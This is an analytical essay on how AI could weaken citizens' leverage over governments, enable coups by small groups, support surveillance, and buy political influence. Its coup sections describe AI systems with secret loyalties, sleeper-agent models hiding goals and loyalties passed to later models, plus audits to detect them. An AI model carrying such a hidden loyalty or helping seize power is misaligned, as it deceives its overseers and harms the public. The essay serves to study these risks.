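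Governments could come to depend less on their citizens without any minister wanting that to happen. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because rival states are doing so, because it costs less than staff, and because an AI official that works as intended does not build a power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Only the last reason has much to do with control, and a finance minister could approve every step just to save money.

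### An illustrative budget

In this invented example, a government raises $100 billion a year, with $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on AI profits. AI then takes over much of the country's work. Total revenue stays the same, but taxes on wages now raise $20 billion and taxes on AI profits raise $80 billion. Tax rates don't change, so the revenue from each tax rises or falls in proportion to the wages or profits being taxed.

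| Event | Effect on the budget when wages supply 80% | Effect when wages supply 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A training programme costs $3 billion and raises wages by 5% | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $2 billion |
| Data centres get first call on electricity, which cuts wages by 10% and raises AI profits by 10% | Loss of $6 billion | Gain of $6 billion |
| A general strike stops all wage tax for a month | Loss of about $6.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion |

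The government's incentives have changed without anyone in this country becoming more callous. The training programme no longer pays for itself, so someone now has to defend it on compassionate grounds. The electricity rule, once a bad deal for the treasury, is now a good one. Strikers used to cost the government a fifteenth of its annual revenue, but now cost it about a sixtieth, provided the AI systems keep running.

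The share of revenue that comes from wages can be misleading, however. Suppose instead that wages hold up and taxes on them still bring in $80 billion, while taxes on AI profits grow to $320 billion. Wages again supply 20% of revenue, but the training programme still earns the treasury $4 billion for an outlay of $3 billion, as it did at the start. The government could now absorb a loss more easily, though, because a 10% fall in wages would cost it 2% of its revenue rather than 8%.

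This richer version is possible. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, so technology that lowered the share would raise pay. The model assumes a competitive economy, and the paper warns of political dangers, including to the stability of democratic governments, if workers own little of the capital. A watchdog that looked only at the wage share of revenue would see no difference between the two versions of the budget, although in one the government has lost most of its direct interest in what people earn.

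Ministers also answer to voters, who keep one vote each however little tax they pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, replies to Kulveit and colleagues that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, so the remedy for political disempowerment is political. In the example, an opposition party could campaign against the electricity rule and win, whatever the treasury preferred. Elections should work best against losses that people feel directly, such as lower pay or higher bills.

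Elections work less well on matters that few voters see. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make every decision but ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and what existing law means. Voters could replace those politicians, but the new ones could consult the same systems. Legal power also has to be backed by practical power. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who stay in their barracks, and AI would reduce those risks. The right to vote therefore answers the argument only as long as courts, officials or security forces will defend it, and citing that right does not explain why they always would.

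### Who would collect the AI profits

The example also assumes that the government manages to tax AI profits. It would have to try, because the amount it can raise from labour is limited. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can yield as a share of national income:

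maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how readily the taxable labour base responds to tax. Labour has received about 60% of American income for more than a century. With ε set at 1 for illustration, that share puts the ceiling at 37.5% of GDP. If labour's share fell to 10%, the ceiling would drop to about 9%, far too little to fund a modern welfare state.

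Capital is harder to tax than wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing a worker. When an AI agent does the same job, the value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax much more lightly. If a foreign company owns the AI, the money may leave the country as a licence fee. The paper contrasts the United States, where the main providers are resident and the government has to decide how to share the gains, with a country like the United Kingdom, which would first have to capture them. Multinationals can also move their intangible assets to low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues point out. Some governments might therefore lose the revenue from wages and gain little in its place. They would be short of money rather than free of their citizens, and perhaps dependent on a foreign company or its home government.

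Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to prevent this, and they want governments to adopt it before AI revenue removes their incentive to help displaced workers. Companies bill for the use of language models by the token, a unit of text. The tax would be a percentage surcharge on those bills, collected where people use the model, regardless of where its servers are.

A successful tax on AI, however, would move a government towards the kind of budget that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The token tax would reduce this problem a little because it falls on final consumers and exempts purchases by businesses, so the treasury would still gain when ordinary people had money to spend. That incentive would be weaker if most of their money came from the treasury.

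### Testing the comparison with oil

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that this mechanism already exists. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue, so it depends less on taxing its citizens. In their summary of the theory, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. If this is right, AI profits might have the same effects as oil revenue.

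Political scientists disagree about whether oil does this. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) counts hundreds of studies since 2001 on whether natural resource wealth harms a country's governance. An earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption.

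Many of the studies behind this view compare countries with one another and find that those with more oil tend to be less democratic. But countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, argues that lasting differences the earlier studies had not measured were probably the most serious source of bias in their results. The paper uses data from 1800 to 2006 and country fixed effects, a method that in effect compares each country with itself at other times. If oil weakens democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to democratise, as its oil income grows. Haber and Menaldo found no such systematic tendency.

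Bad politics may also cause dependence on oil. A civil war, for example, may leave a country with little else to sell. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte that distinguishes having resources from depending on them. They found that resource abundance was associated with faster growth and better institutions, and they argue that conflict and poor institutions lead to dependence.

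In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and models. They conclude that the sceptics might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that from about 1980 oil wealth clearly hindered transitions to democracy. They argue that foreign companies used to take most of the profits, and that oil started to protect autocrats in developing countries once their governments had captured the money. Other political scientists doubt even this, and attribute the pattern to historical events particular to the Middle East and North Africa.

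On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the analogy does. Oil money has probably helped existing autocracies survive since about 1980, but this doesn't mean that it turns established democracies into autocracies. The usual counterexample is Norway, a democracy that puts its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund. For AI, this suggests that a change in revenue would help authoritarian governments more than it would threaten democracies with strong courts and parties. If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, ownership also matters a great deal, because a country whose AI profits flow abroad would resemble the oil producers before nationalisation, whose governments had not yet become rentiers.

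AI could also make states less dependent on their citizens than oil has. Oil revenue pays for police but cannot replace them, so the rulers of oil states have always needed large numbers of people to staff their ministries and armies. AI could reduce the need for citizens' revenue and their service at the same time, which no rentier state has experienced. Unlike an oilfield, however, an AI company may be able to move its profits or threaten to leave, so a government living on AI taxes might no longer depend on its voters but still depend on those companies.

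### Why one system may not correct another

AI could weaken some of society's defences against the abuse of power. Governments can regulate companies that grow too powerful, and the press and public opinion can push back when governments go wrong. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list consumer choice, strikes, reputational pressure and lawsuits as people's checks on companies, and regulation, antitrust law, taxation and procurement as governments' checks. Strikes lose force when AI can do the strikers' work, and consumer choice loses force when households have a smaller share of the money. Regulation also becomes more expensive for governments. In the invented budget, a safety rule that cut AI profits by a quarter would cost the treasury $5 billion before the change and $20 billion after it.

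Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the links between economy, culture and state can spread any kind of influence, good or bad. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. Governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes, which shows that the same links can also help correct harm. But this took a long time, and the doctors, voters and juries who brought it about were people governments and companies needed.

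Solving one problem can also create another, and redistribution is the most important case. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, and people might live well. But they would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues think would shift economic leverage from citizens to the government. An official who could suspend a family's only income would have more power over that family than any tax collector has now. Universal payments, fixed by law and hard to suspend, would reduce the danger, but only if courts could still make a government obey the law.

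Giving people shares in AI companies instead of payments would leave them with property of their own. But Beren Millidge, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ownership may not be enough to keep power. The English landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, yet still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Culture presents a similar problem, because a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would have to decide what counts as manipulative, and it could use that authority against its critics. Giving voters more direct control over the government would also give more influence over policy to whoever shaped public opinion. Companies, states and individuals each have their own reasons to use more AI, so the different systems might well weaken at the same time.

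These are good reasons to doubt that checks and balances will solve the problem on their own, but they do not show that the systems will weaken one another. If the links between them are neutral, a healthy system can strengthen a failing one as easily as a failing one can weaken it. A spiral requires each loss of influence to cause a further loss at least as large, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the size of any of these effects.

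### When deliberation looks like a cost

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) hypothesises that the spiral could start inside institutions through policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden dangers. Sahoo imagines a future in which AI systems choose what officials see and favour whatever attracts attention, so officials face one urgent problem after another. Consulting experts and the public takes weeks while an AI recommendation takes seconds, so managers come to regard human deliberation as inefficient and cut it. The analysts who studied long-term risks leave or move to emergency work. With less expertise, the institution delegates more to AI, and eventually nobody there can tell whether a recommendation is wrong. Elections continue and parliaments still vote on budgets, but the people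 voting can do little except approve what the AI systems have prepared.

Sahoo puts this into an equation. Let C be an institution's capacity to challenge and change AI recommendations, and D the share of decisions it delegates. Each year,

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

An institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its remaining capacity a year and have about 6% left after 15 years. In Sahoo's baseline simulation, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower decay moves that point to 40 to 50 years, and faster decay moves it to 8 to 12 years. Formal procedures for contesting decisions delay it by several years but do not prevent it.

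The agreement between the scenarios means less than it seems to, because decline is built into the model. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity cannot rise, and it falls every year in any institution that delegates anything. The rates are also best treated as assumptions. Sahoo cites one work as showing that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice, but its title is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Another, cited for losses during organisational succession, is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

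Sahoo's historical check also has problems. The paper reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. This fits the idea that emergencies crowd out planning, but AI was not allocating the money, and political decisions could explain the same fall. The paper also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, which cannot be right because the government spent well over $2 trillion that year.

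Sahoo's account of office life is plausible and testable. If it is right, agencies that rely heavily on AI should lose experienced policy staff faster than similar agencies that do not, and their officials should overrule the systems less and less often. A decline in overruling would be ambiguous evidence, because officials would also overrule a system less often if it had improved. Sahoo also warns that a formal right to object can make people trust a system more even when almost no objection succeeds, a point that does not depend on Sahoo's model. An appeals office therefore needs to publish how many appeals succeed, as well as how many it receives.

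### AI on the side of citizens

Citizens, as well as states, can use AI. Page describes people using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. This kind of fact-checking currently takes time and expertise that few voters have. Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which using AI models to research political questions made people more accurate and better at telling true information from false. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 that uses software called Rosie to search the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious items and publish those items for anyone to examine.

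These benefits are real but so far modest. Participants in the experiment gained only about as much as people who used ordinary internet searches. Page's hopeful scenario also depends on AI serving each user's interests and on companies having little central influence over its answers. Knowing about an abuse does not give citizens the power to end it. East Germans knew that the Stasi existed, but that knowledge alone did not enable them to stop it. Similarly, Rosie can find a dubious restaurant bill, but voters, prosecutors or colleagues must still be able to penalize the politician.

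AI could go further and represent people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would faithfully argue for a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. A tenant's delegate might read every draft housing rule, object to clauses that would hurt her and bargain with the landlords' delegates over the wording. Very few people can pay for that kind of representation now. Delegates would partly answer the complaint that automated government moves too quickly for the public to follow.

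A well-aligned AI system might also warn a minister that closing another office staffed by people would leave the public with less influence over the state. The minister might agree and close the office anyway because a neighbouring country had already closed its own. Kulveit and colleagues think alignment of this kind would not be sufficient. Every system could do exactly what its user asked, and the combined result could still be a society that nobody would have chosen. An AI delegate can argue a citizen's case better than she could, but it similarly cannot make the government listen if the government no longer needs her.

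In early December 2026, the debate turned to whether people should deliberately hand power to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that many participants opposed doing so, but that many also came to see how strong the pressure would be, even with aligned superintelligence. He argues that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." Citizens who rely on AI to defend them against an automated state face a smaller version of the same problem, because they too would be leaving the important work to a machine.

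### How quickly governments change

Governments are slow to adopt new technology, which may be the best reason to think that states will not soon depend less on their citizens. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Even when a capable model exists, regulation, professional norms, political resistance and inertia all slow the changes it could bring to a ministry. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, expected transformative economic and social effects to take decades.

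If they are right, Sahoo's 15 years looks far too short, and voters will have many elections to notice what is happening and change course. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on speed. A slow loss of influence can be harder to resist than a quick one, because each year's change is too small to provoke protests. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept that extra time helps only if someone uses it, since they regard existing institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform and criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

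Different parts of the same government may also automate at very different speeds. A tax office with old computers and a strong union could take thirty years. An army threatened by its neighbour's drones has reason to move much faster, as does a ruler who fears the army.

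## How a small group could use AI to take and keep power

Rulers who fear their own armies might want to replace the soldiers with machines that obey nobody else. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most capable AI.

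### Why rulers have always needed other people

A ruler's orders have no effect unless many people carry them out. Davidson explained how this affects coups in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP in August 2025, drawing on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. According to Singh, soldiers badly want to avoid fighting one another, so in a crisis each tries to join whichever side the others seem to be joining. A government that most of the army dislikes can stay in office because every soldier expects the rest to defend it. For the same reason, a minority can bring down a government that most of the army supports if the majority believes the outcome is already settled. Davidson thinks a tenth of the armed forces could be enough.

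Soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, which helps protect those democracies from coups. Even a successful coup can be undone, because its leaders still depend on other people. Davidson mentioned a case in Ghana where military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government because they could not run the country well amid such widespread discontent.

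If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, someone planning a coup would need to persuade far fewer people. Robots built to obey one person would follow orders regardless of which side others took. They would not have to make up the whole army, as long as the human soldiers stood aside. The new ruler could later use AI to replace even the people who had helped with the coup, which Forethought considers unprecedented. Dictators have usually had to keep their allies content, and those allies have sometimes removed them.

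### Singular loyalty

Singular loyalty, the simplest of the three risk factors in the Forethought report, means that an AI workforce is openly built to obey one person or a small group. A president could argue for an AI army of this kind on the grounds that the president commands the armed forces and that existing drones do not check whether orders are legal. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but that he could not be confident the text rules it out.

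Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect strong pressure in the other direction, because military and government systems would attract a lot of scrutiny. But a war or other emergency could cut that scrutiny short. It is also unclear what a law-abiding AI official should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. If it followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writer would have too much power. If it always deferred to a court, the judges could stage a coup, whereas today an army would probably ignore a supreme court that also claimed to be the legislature. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Forethought recommends testing AI systems and their rules on a huge number of strange cases, which should reduce surprises, although people would still have to decide which answers were right.

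AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that AI systems that never broke the law could also block justified rebellions, such as the one that created the United States. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. He added that when a government automates its army, it determines in advance which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone chose that side carefully.

### Secret loyalty

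An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but has a hidden disposition to serve someone else. Secret loyalties would be more useful to the leader of an AI company than to a head of state, who can often demand obedience openly. Forethought describes a chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research and obey the chief executive alone. With few human employees left to notice, those systems could pass a hidden loyalty on to each new generation of models, until governments and armed forces were using models that had it.

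Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that adding it to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave reasons why a coup by an AI company might fail even with much better AI. Old models and training records could survive, so a test invented five years later might expose the AI's secret loyalty. Armed forces would probably use hundreds of different specialised systems rather than copies of one model, and their contractors would review the designs. A president who openly asks for loyal AI would not need to hide that loyalty from tests or reviews.

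Filan suggested another deterrent. An executive who can give an AI system a hidden loyalty ought to worry that the system already has hidden goals of its own. Even if the executive were 95% sure it had none, they would be taking a 5% chance of helping an AI take over, in exchange for more power on top of an already comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the system widely has already accepted most of that risk. But he agreed that plotters would want to spread their AI faster than they otherwise would, and that fear of misalignment might deter some of them.

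### Exclusive access

The third risk factor is that a few people could have much better AI than everyone else. If all parties had equally good systems, a president's AI legal strategist would face an opposition strategist of the same quality. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a gap instead. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. The first developer to automate its own research might gain a large lead, and a government might merge the leading projects for national security.

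Access could also narrow inside each organisation. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and would probably withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and from many employees. A chief executive or head of state could still demand access to those abilities. Today a company has to give its researchers access because they do the research, but it would no longer have that reason once AI does the research instead.

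Davidson told AXRP that it is much less clear that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. Its most obvious use would be to help get loyal systems into important institutions, through better political advice or technical work. A president who already had a loyal robot army would have little need for better advice.

### Sudden coups and slow erosion

A military coup is abrupt and illegal, and historians can usually date it. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Democratic backsliding is slower. An elected leader weakens the courts, the legislature and the press in steps, many of them legal, and in extreme cases nothing can restrain the leader by the end. Political scientists call that end point an executive coup or self-coup. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades. Most observers considered it authoritarian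 by 2020, but the change is much harder to date than a military coup.

A sudden coup becomes much easier if robots replace soldiers, but erosion could begin with software that does clerical work. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every donor to the opposition for minor tax errors, and each investigation might be lawful. It could also automate its electoral commission, removing human officials who might have refused an improper order or told a journalist about it.

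Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup of either kind. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described a future United States that still holds elections. The parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the largest handouts, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that some people are trying to bring it about. Hadshar finds deliberate efforts of this kind more worrying than impersonal forces, and thinks they will probably happen.

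Either route could be hard to reverse. A coup gives people a clear event to resist, but resistance like Ghana's works by withholding cooperation, and an automated state would need much less cooperation. Erosion leaves courts and elections partly working for longer, but its opponents may never agree on when to act, and a new government might inherit offices that no longer have staff able to run them without the old leader's software. Hadshar adds that if one power came to dominate the world, no outside rival would be left to bring it down.

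Loyal AI could also defend democracy, as Finnveden and colleagues suggested in their work on lock-in. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson added that law-abiding AI officials might resist a would-be autocrat better than human officials, who can lose their nerve. He therefore thinks much depends on what loyalties AI systems have when institutions first hand work over to them.

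### Six systems already in use

Governments already use much simpler AI to watch, classify and detain people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six such systems. They chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had credible evidence of machine learning or similar methods and enough public documentation in English. They also wanted a range of political regimes, classified using two democracy indexes. They had expected democratic, authoritarian and hybrid regimes to differ, but the six cases come from four democracies and two autocracies, with no hybrid regimes.

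| System | Country and type of regime | Main use | One problem the study describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Police and private customers track number plates | Police give vague reasons for their searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Police look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
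| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Amsterdam checked welfare applications for fraud | In testing, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy (used in Gaza) | The army identified suspected militants as targets | According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy (used in Xinjiang) | Police look for supposed security threats | It combines medical, location and communications data and targets Uyghurs |
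| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Moscow metro passengers pay by face scan | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages, including the original idea, public justification, purchasing, design, testing, launch, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that could support six authoritarian traits: concentrated coercive power, weaker accountability, safeguards that exist only in name, control of information, preemptive repression, and the exclusion of particular groups. Their evidence included technical audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

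They found enabling features in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. Several governments had connected databases that people would not expect the police to use. Sfera, for example, draws on passport and public-service records. Safeguards often depended on users who had little reason to follow them. The Israeli army said that its analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law, but according to investigative reports, many confirmed only that the target was male.

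Centralised systems can escape oversight because the executive protects them. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, for instance, exempts the police and security services. In the study's most unusual finding, Sania and colleagues argue that fragmentation also helps Flock's network to escape oversight. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data their cameras collect, local police search it, and informal arrangements allow federal agencies to get round state limits on sharing it. The company has no way to detect abuse by its users. A legislature that wanted to stop a particular practice would struggle to find anyone with the authority to end it.

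Flock is the only strongly fragmented case of the six, so it shows that fragmentation can have this effect, but not how often. The study also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later research, so it can't show that regime type makes little difference. Officials had formally dismantled only Amsterdam's system, after a series of bias audits, citing test results that showed it performed worse than the existing process. But the American and British systems were still expanding, as were those in Moscow and Xinjiang.

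### Does the argument expect too much of AI?

The coup argument assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out, as Forethought acknowledges. All three risk factors depend on much more advanced systems, and the full scenario also requires robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar respond that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, and that countries need safeguards in place before it arrives. At least one relevant ability has advanced since then. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, reports that AI systems can now discover a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software.

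Sania and colleagues argue that AI can support authoritarian practices without being highly capable. In Xinjiang, the police reportedly detained people based on simple rules. But this doesn't prove the coup argument, because Sfera and the Xinjiang platform still need police officers to make the arrests. Existing AI can make a ruler's loyal police more effective, but it can't yet replace them, which is what would make one-person rule possible.

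### Rivals as a check on one another

Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to stage a coup. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and each country has several suppliers that would have to conspire. Competing AI developers might similarly keep one another in check. Davidson thinks even two companies would provide much of the benefit, because each could examine the other's models, and a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would not strongly suggest the same loyalty in the other's.

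This protection could fail if one company pulled ahead. The leading developers have recently been only a few months apart, but Planned Obsolescence argues that a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability once AI is doing AI research. Keeping several companies level is hard, and the blog points out that a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. Rival developers would also be a weaker check on a president than on a company, because a competitor's AI can warn that a loyal robot army is dangerous but has no legal authority to command the robots.

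Safeguards against one group can strengthen another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies would make a company coup less likely but could make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Auditing models for secret loyalties might prevent a well-intentioned company from disabling its systems during a government power grab. Dividing control among many organisations can also leave nobody responsible for stopping abuse, as in Flock's example.

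### When fear of a coup justifies centralisation

A government could use the threat of a coup by a company to justify taking over AI development. Its leaders might believe they were protecting democracy and still end up with the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore advise against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If there is one, they want courts, legislators from all the main parties and preferably allied countries to oversee it. They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

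Davidson told AXRP that existing restraints on AI companies and on the executive were so weak that a carefully designed, centralised national project could be safer than the status quo. He would still prefer several companies under strong regulation. His comparison depends heavily on careful design, and a government that took control in a panic would have little time for it.

The Forethought report gives two reasons why leaders might accept limits on themselves. The first is that nobody can be sure who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in making a seizure impossible. This reason is more persuasive for a senator than for a president who already controls the leading project. The second is that many people would take power only if an easy opportunity arose, and ordinary safeguards could prevent that opportunity without having to be strong enough to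 stop a determined plotter.

### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in July 2025, Davidson roughly estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over the next 30 years. He thought political trends alone, without AI, might justify around 2%. He gave no number for the next five years but would not rule a coup out. His estimate reflected rapid progress in AI, little interest in regulating the companies and weak constraints on the president.

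Davidson gave AXRP the same 10% estimate the following month, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". When Filan asked for the reasoning, Davidson suggested that someone has to decide to do something outrageous and that the attempt has to work, each with a chance of about 40%. Multiplying those gives 16%, though some earlier steps that he described as fairly likely could lower it. He then wondered whether he should add the company and presidential routes together. If each independently had a 16% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 29%.

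The calculated answer changes easily, and Davidson did not claim it was precise. He thought countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, were at much greater risk of an executive coup, because their leaders have completed half the process or more. He gave no figure for either country.

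## Political spending by the AI industry and government dependence on its products

An AI company can gain lasting influence over a government without a coup. It can help elect lawmakers and then persuade them, or it can sell the government a product that officials later find hard to replace. Companies must pay for electoral influence again at every election, but a government's dependence on a product can last as long as the routines officials have built around it, and voters rarely get a say in that dependence.

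The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide the best evidence so far about the industry's electoral influence. AI executives, investors and companies funded two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Each has a non-profit arm that campaigns on policy, as well as super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

### Who paid, and for what

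The super PAC network Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million from backers including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2025). The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to filings described by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Brockman and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. The network has one super PAC for Republicans and another for Democrats, and an offshoot called Build American AI runs advertisements for federal rather than state regulation.

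Two former members of Congress launched Public First a few months later to oppose it. Their non-profit, Public First Action, lobbies officials and supports two election committees, again one for each party. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said in its July announcement that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's election spending, and several employees also gave. Public First Action does not publish its donors' names, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had contributed.

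Anthropic's restriction is narrower than it may sound, because a gift for policy advertising frees other donors' money for campaigns. Money given to Build American AI has the same effect.

Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national framework that would override many state laws. Public First wants stricter rules and defends state laws until Congress passes something strong enough to replace them. But CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that they disagree less than the labels "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation" suggest. Both want to protect children online, and Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers, after the governor persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements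 and penalties.

Both sides say they are acting in the public interest. Leading the Future cites jobs and competition with China, while Anthropic says the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both sets of policies would also affect the donors' businesses. Lighter rules would save money for the many AI companies Andreessen Horowitz has invested in. Stricter rules might cost Anthropic less than they would cost a rival that does less safety testing, although Anthropic wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

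### How much they spent

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against | About $15 million in support |

These totals, from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit shortly after the election, add up to at least $117 million. Stan cites a tracker that counted only $79 million in AI super PAC spending, across 68 House and Senate seats. The figures probably differ because they include different kinds of spending. For example, the tracker excludes state races, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Public First's own total may also include policy advertising and transfers to other committees. The $79 million is the better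 figure for spending on particular congressional seats.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records and independent race ratings to calculate that 5% of the industry's direct election spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October, before the last days of spending. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on party primaries, including $21.3 million on one person.

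That person was Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. Sledge's total is slightly below the roughly $23 million in the table, but in both, Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining a supporter of its policies.

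The network may have sent a warning to other legislators, but it also lost donations. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

Other special interests outspent the AI industry in the election. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. AI money also went to state contests, for which Meta planned to put $65 million into two super PACs, according to Politico figures cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

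### Why a high win rate shows little

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won. This 85% success rate is compatible with the network having changed no results, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. In a hypothetical case, a committee that supported 40 candidates with a 97% chance of victory each and eight with a 50% chance each should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money had no effect.

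Fairshake won about 91% of its races in 2026, but most of those races were safe. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to candidates who lost.

The AI networks' records are also hard to interpret because the networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Both supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, so a victory for him would count as a success for each. Leading the Future's advertisements often avoided AI and discussed subjects such as immigration, so candidates they helped did not necessarily win because voters agreed with the network about AI.

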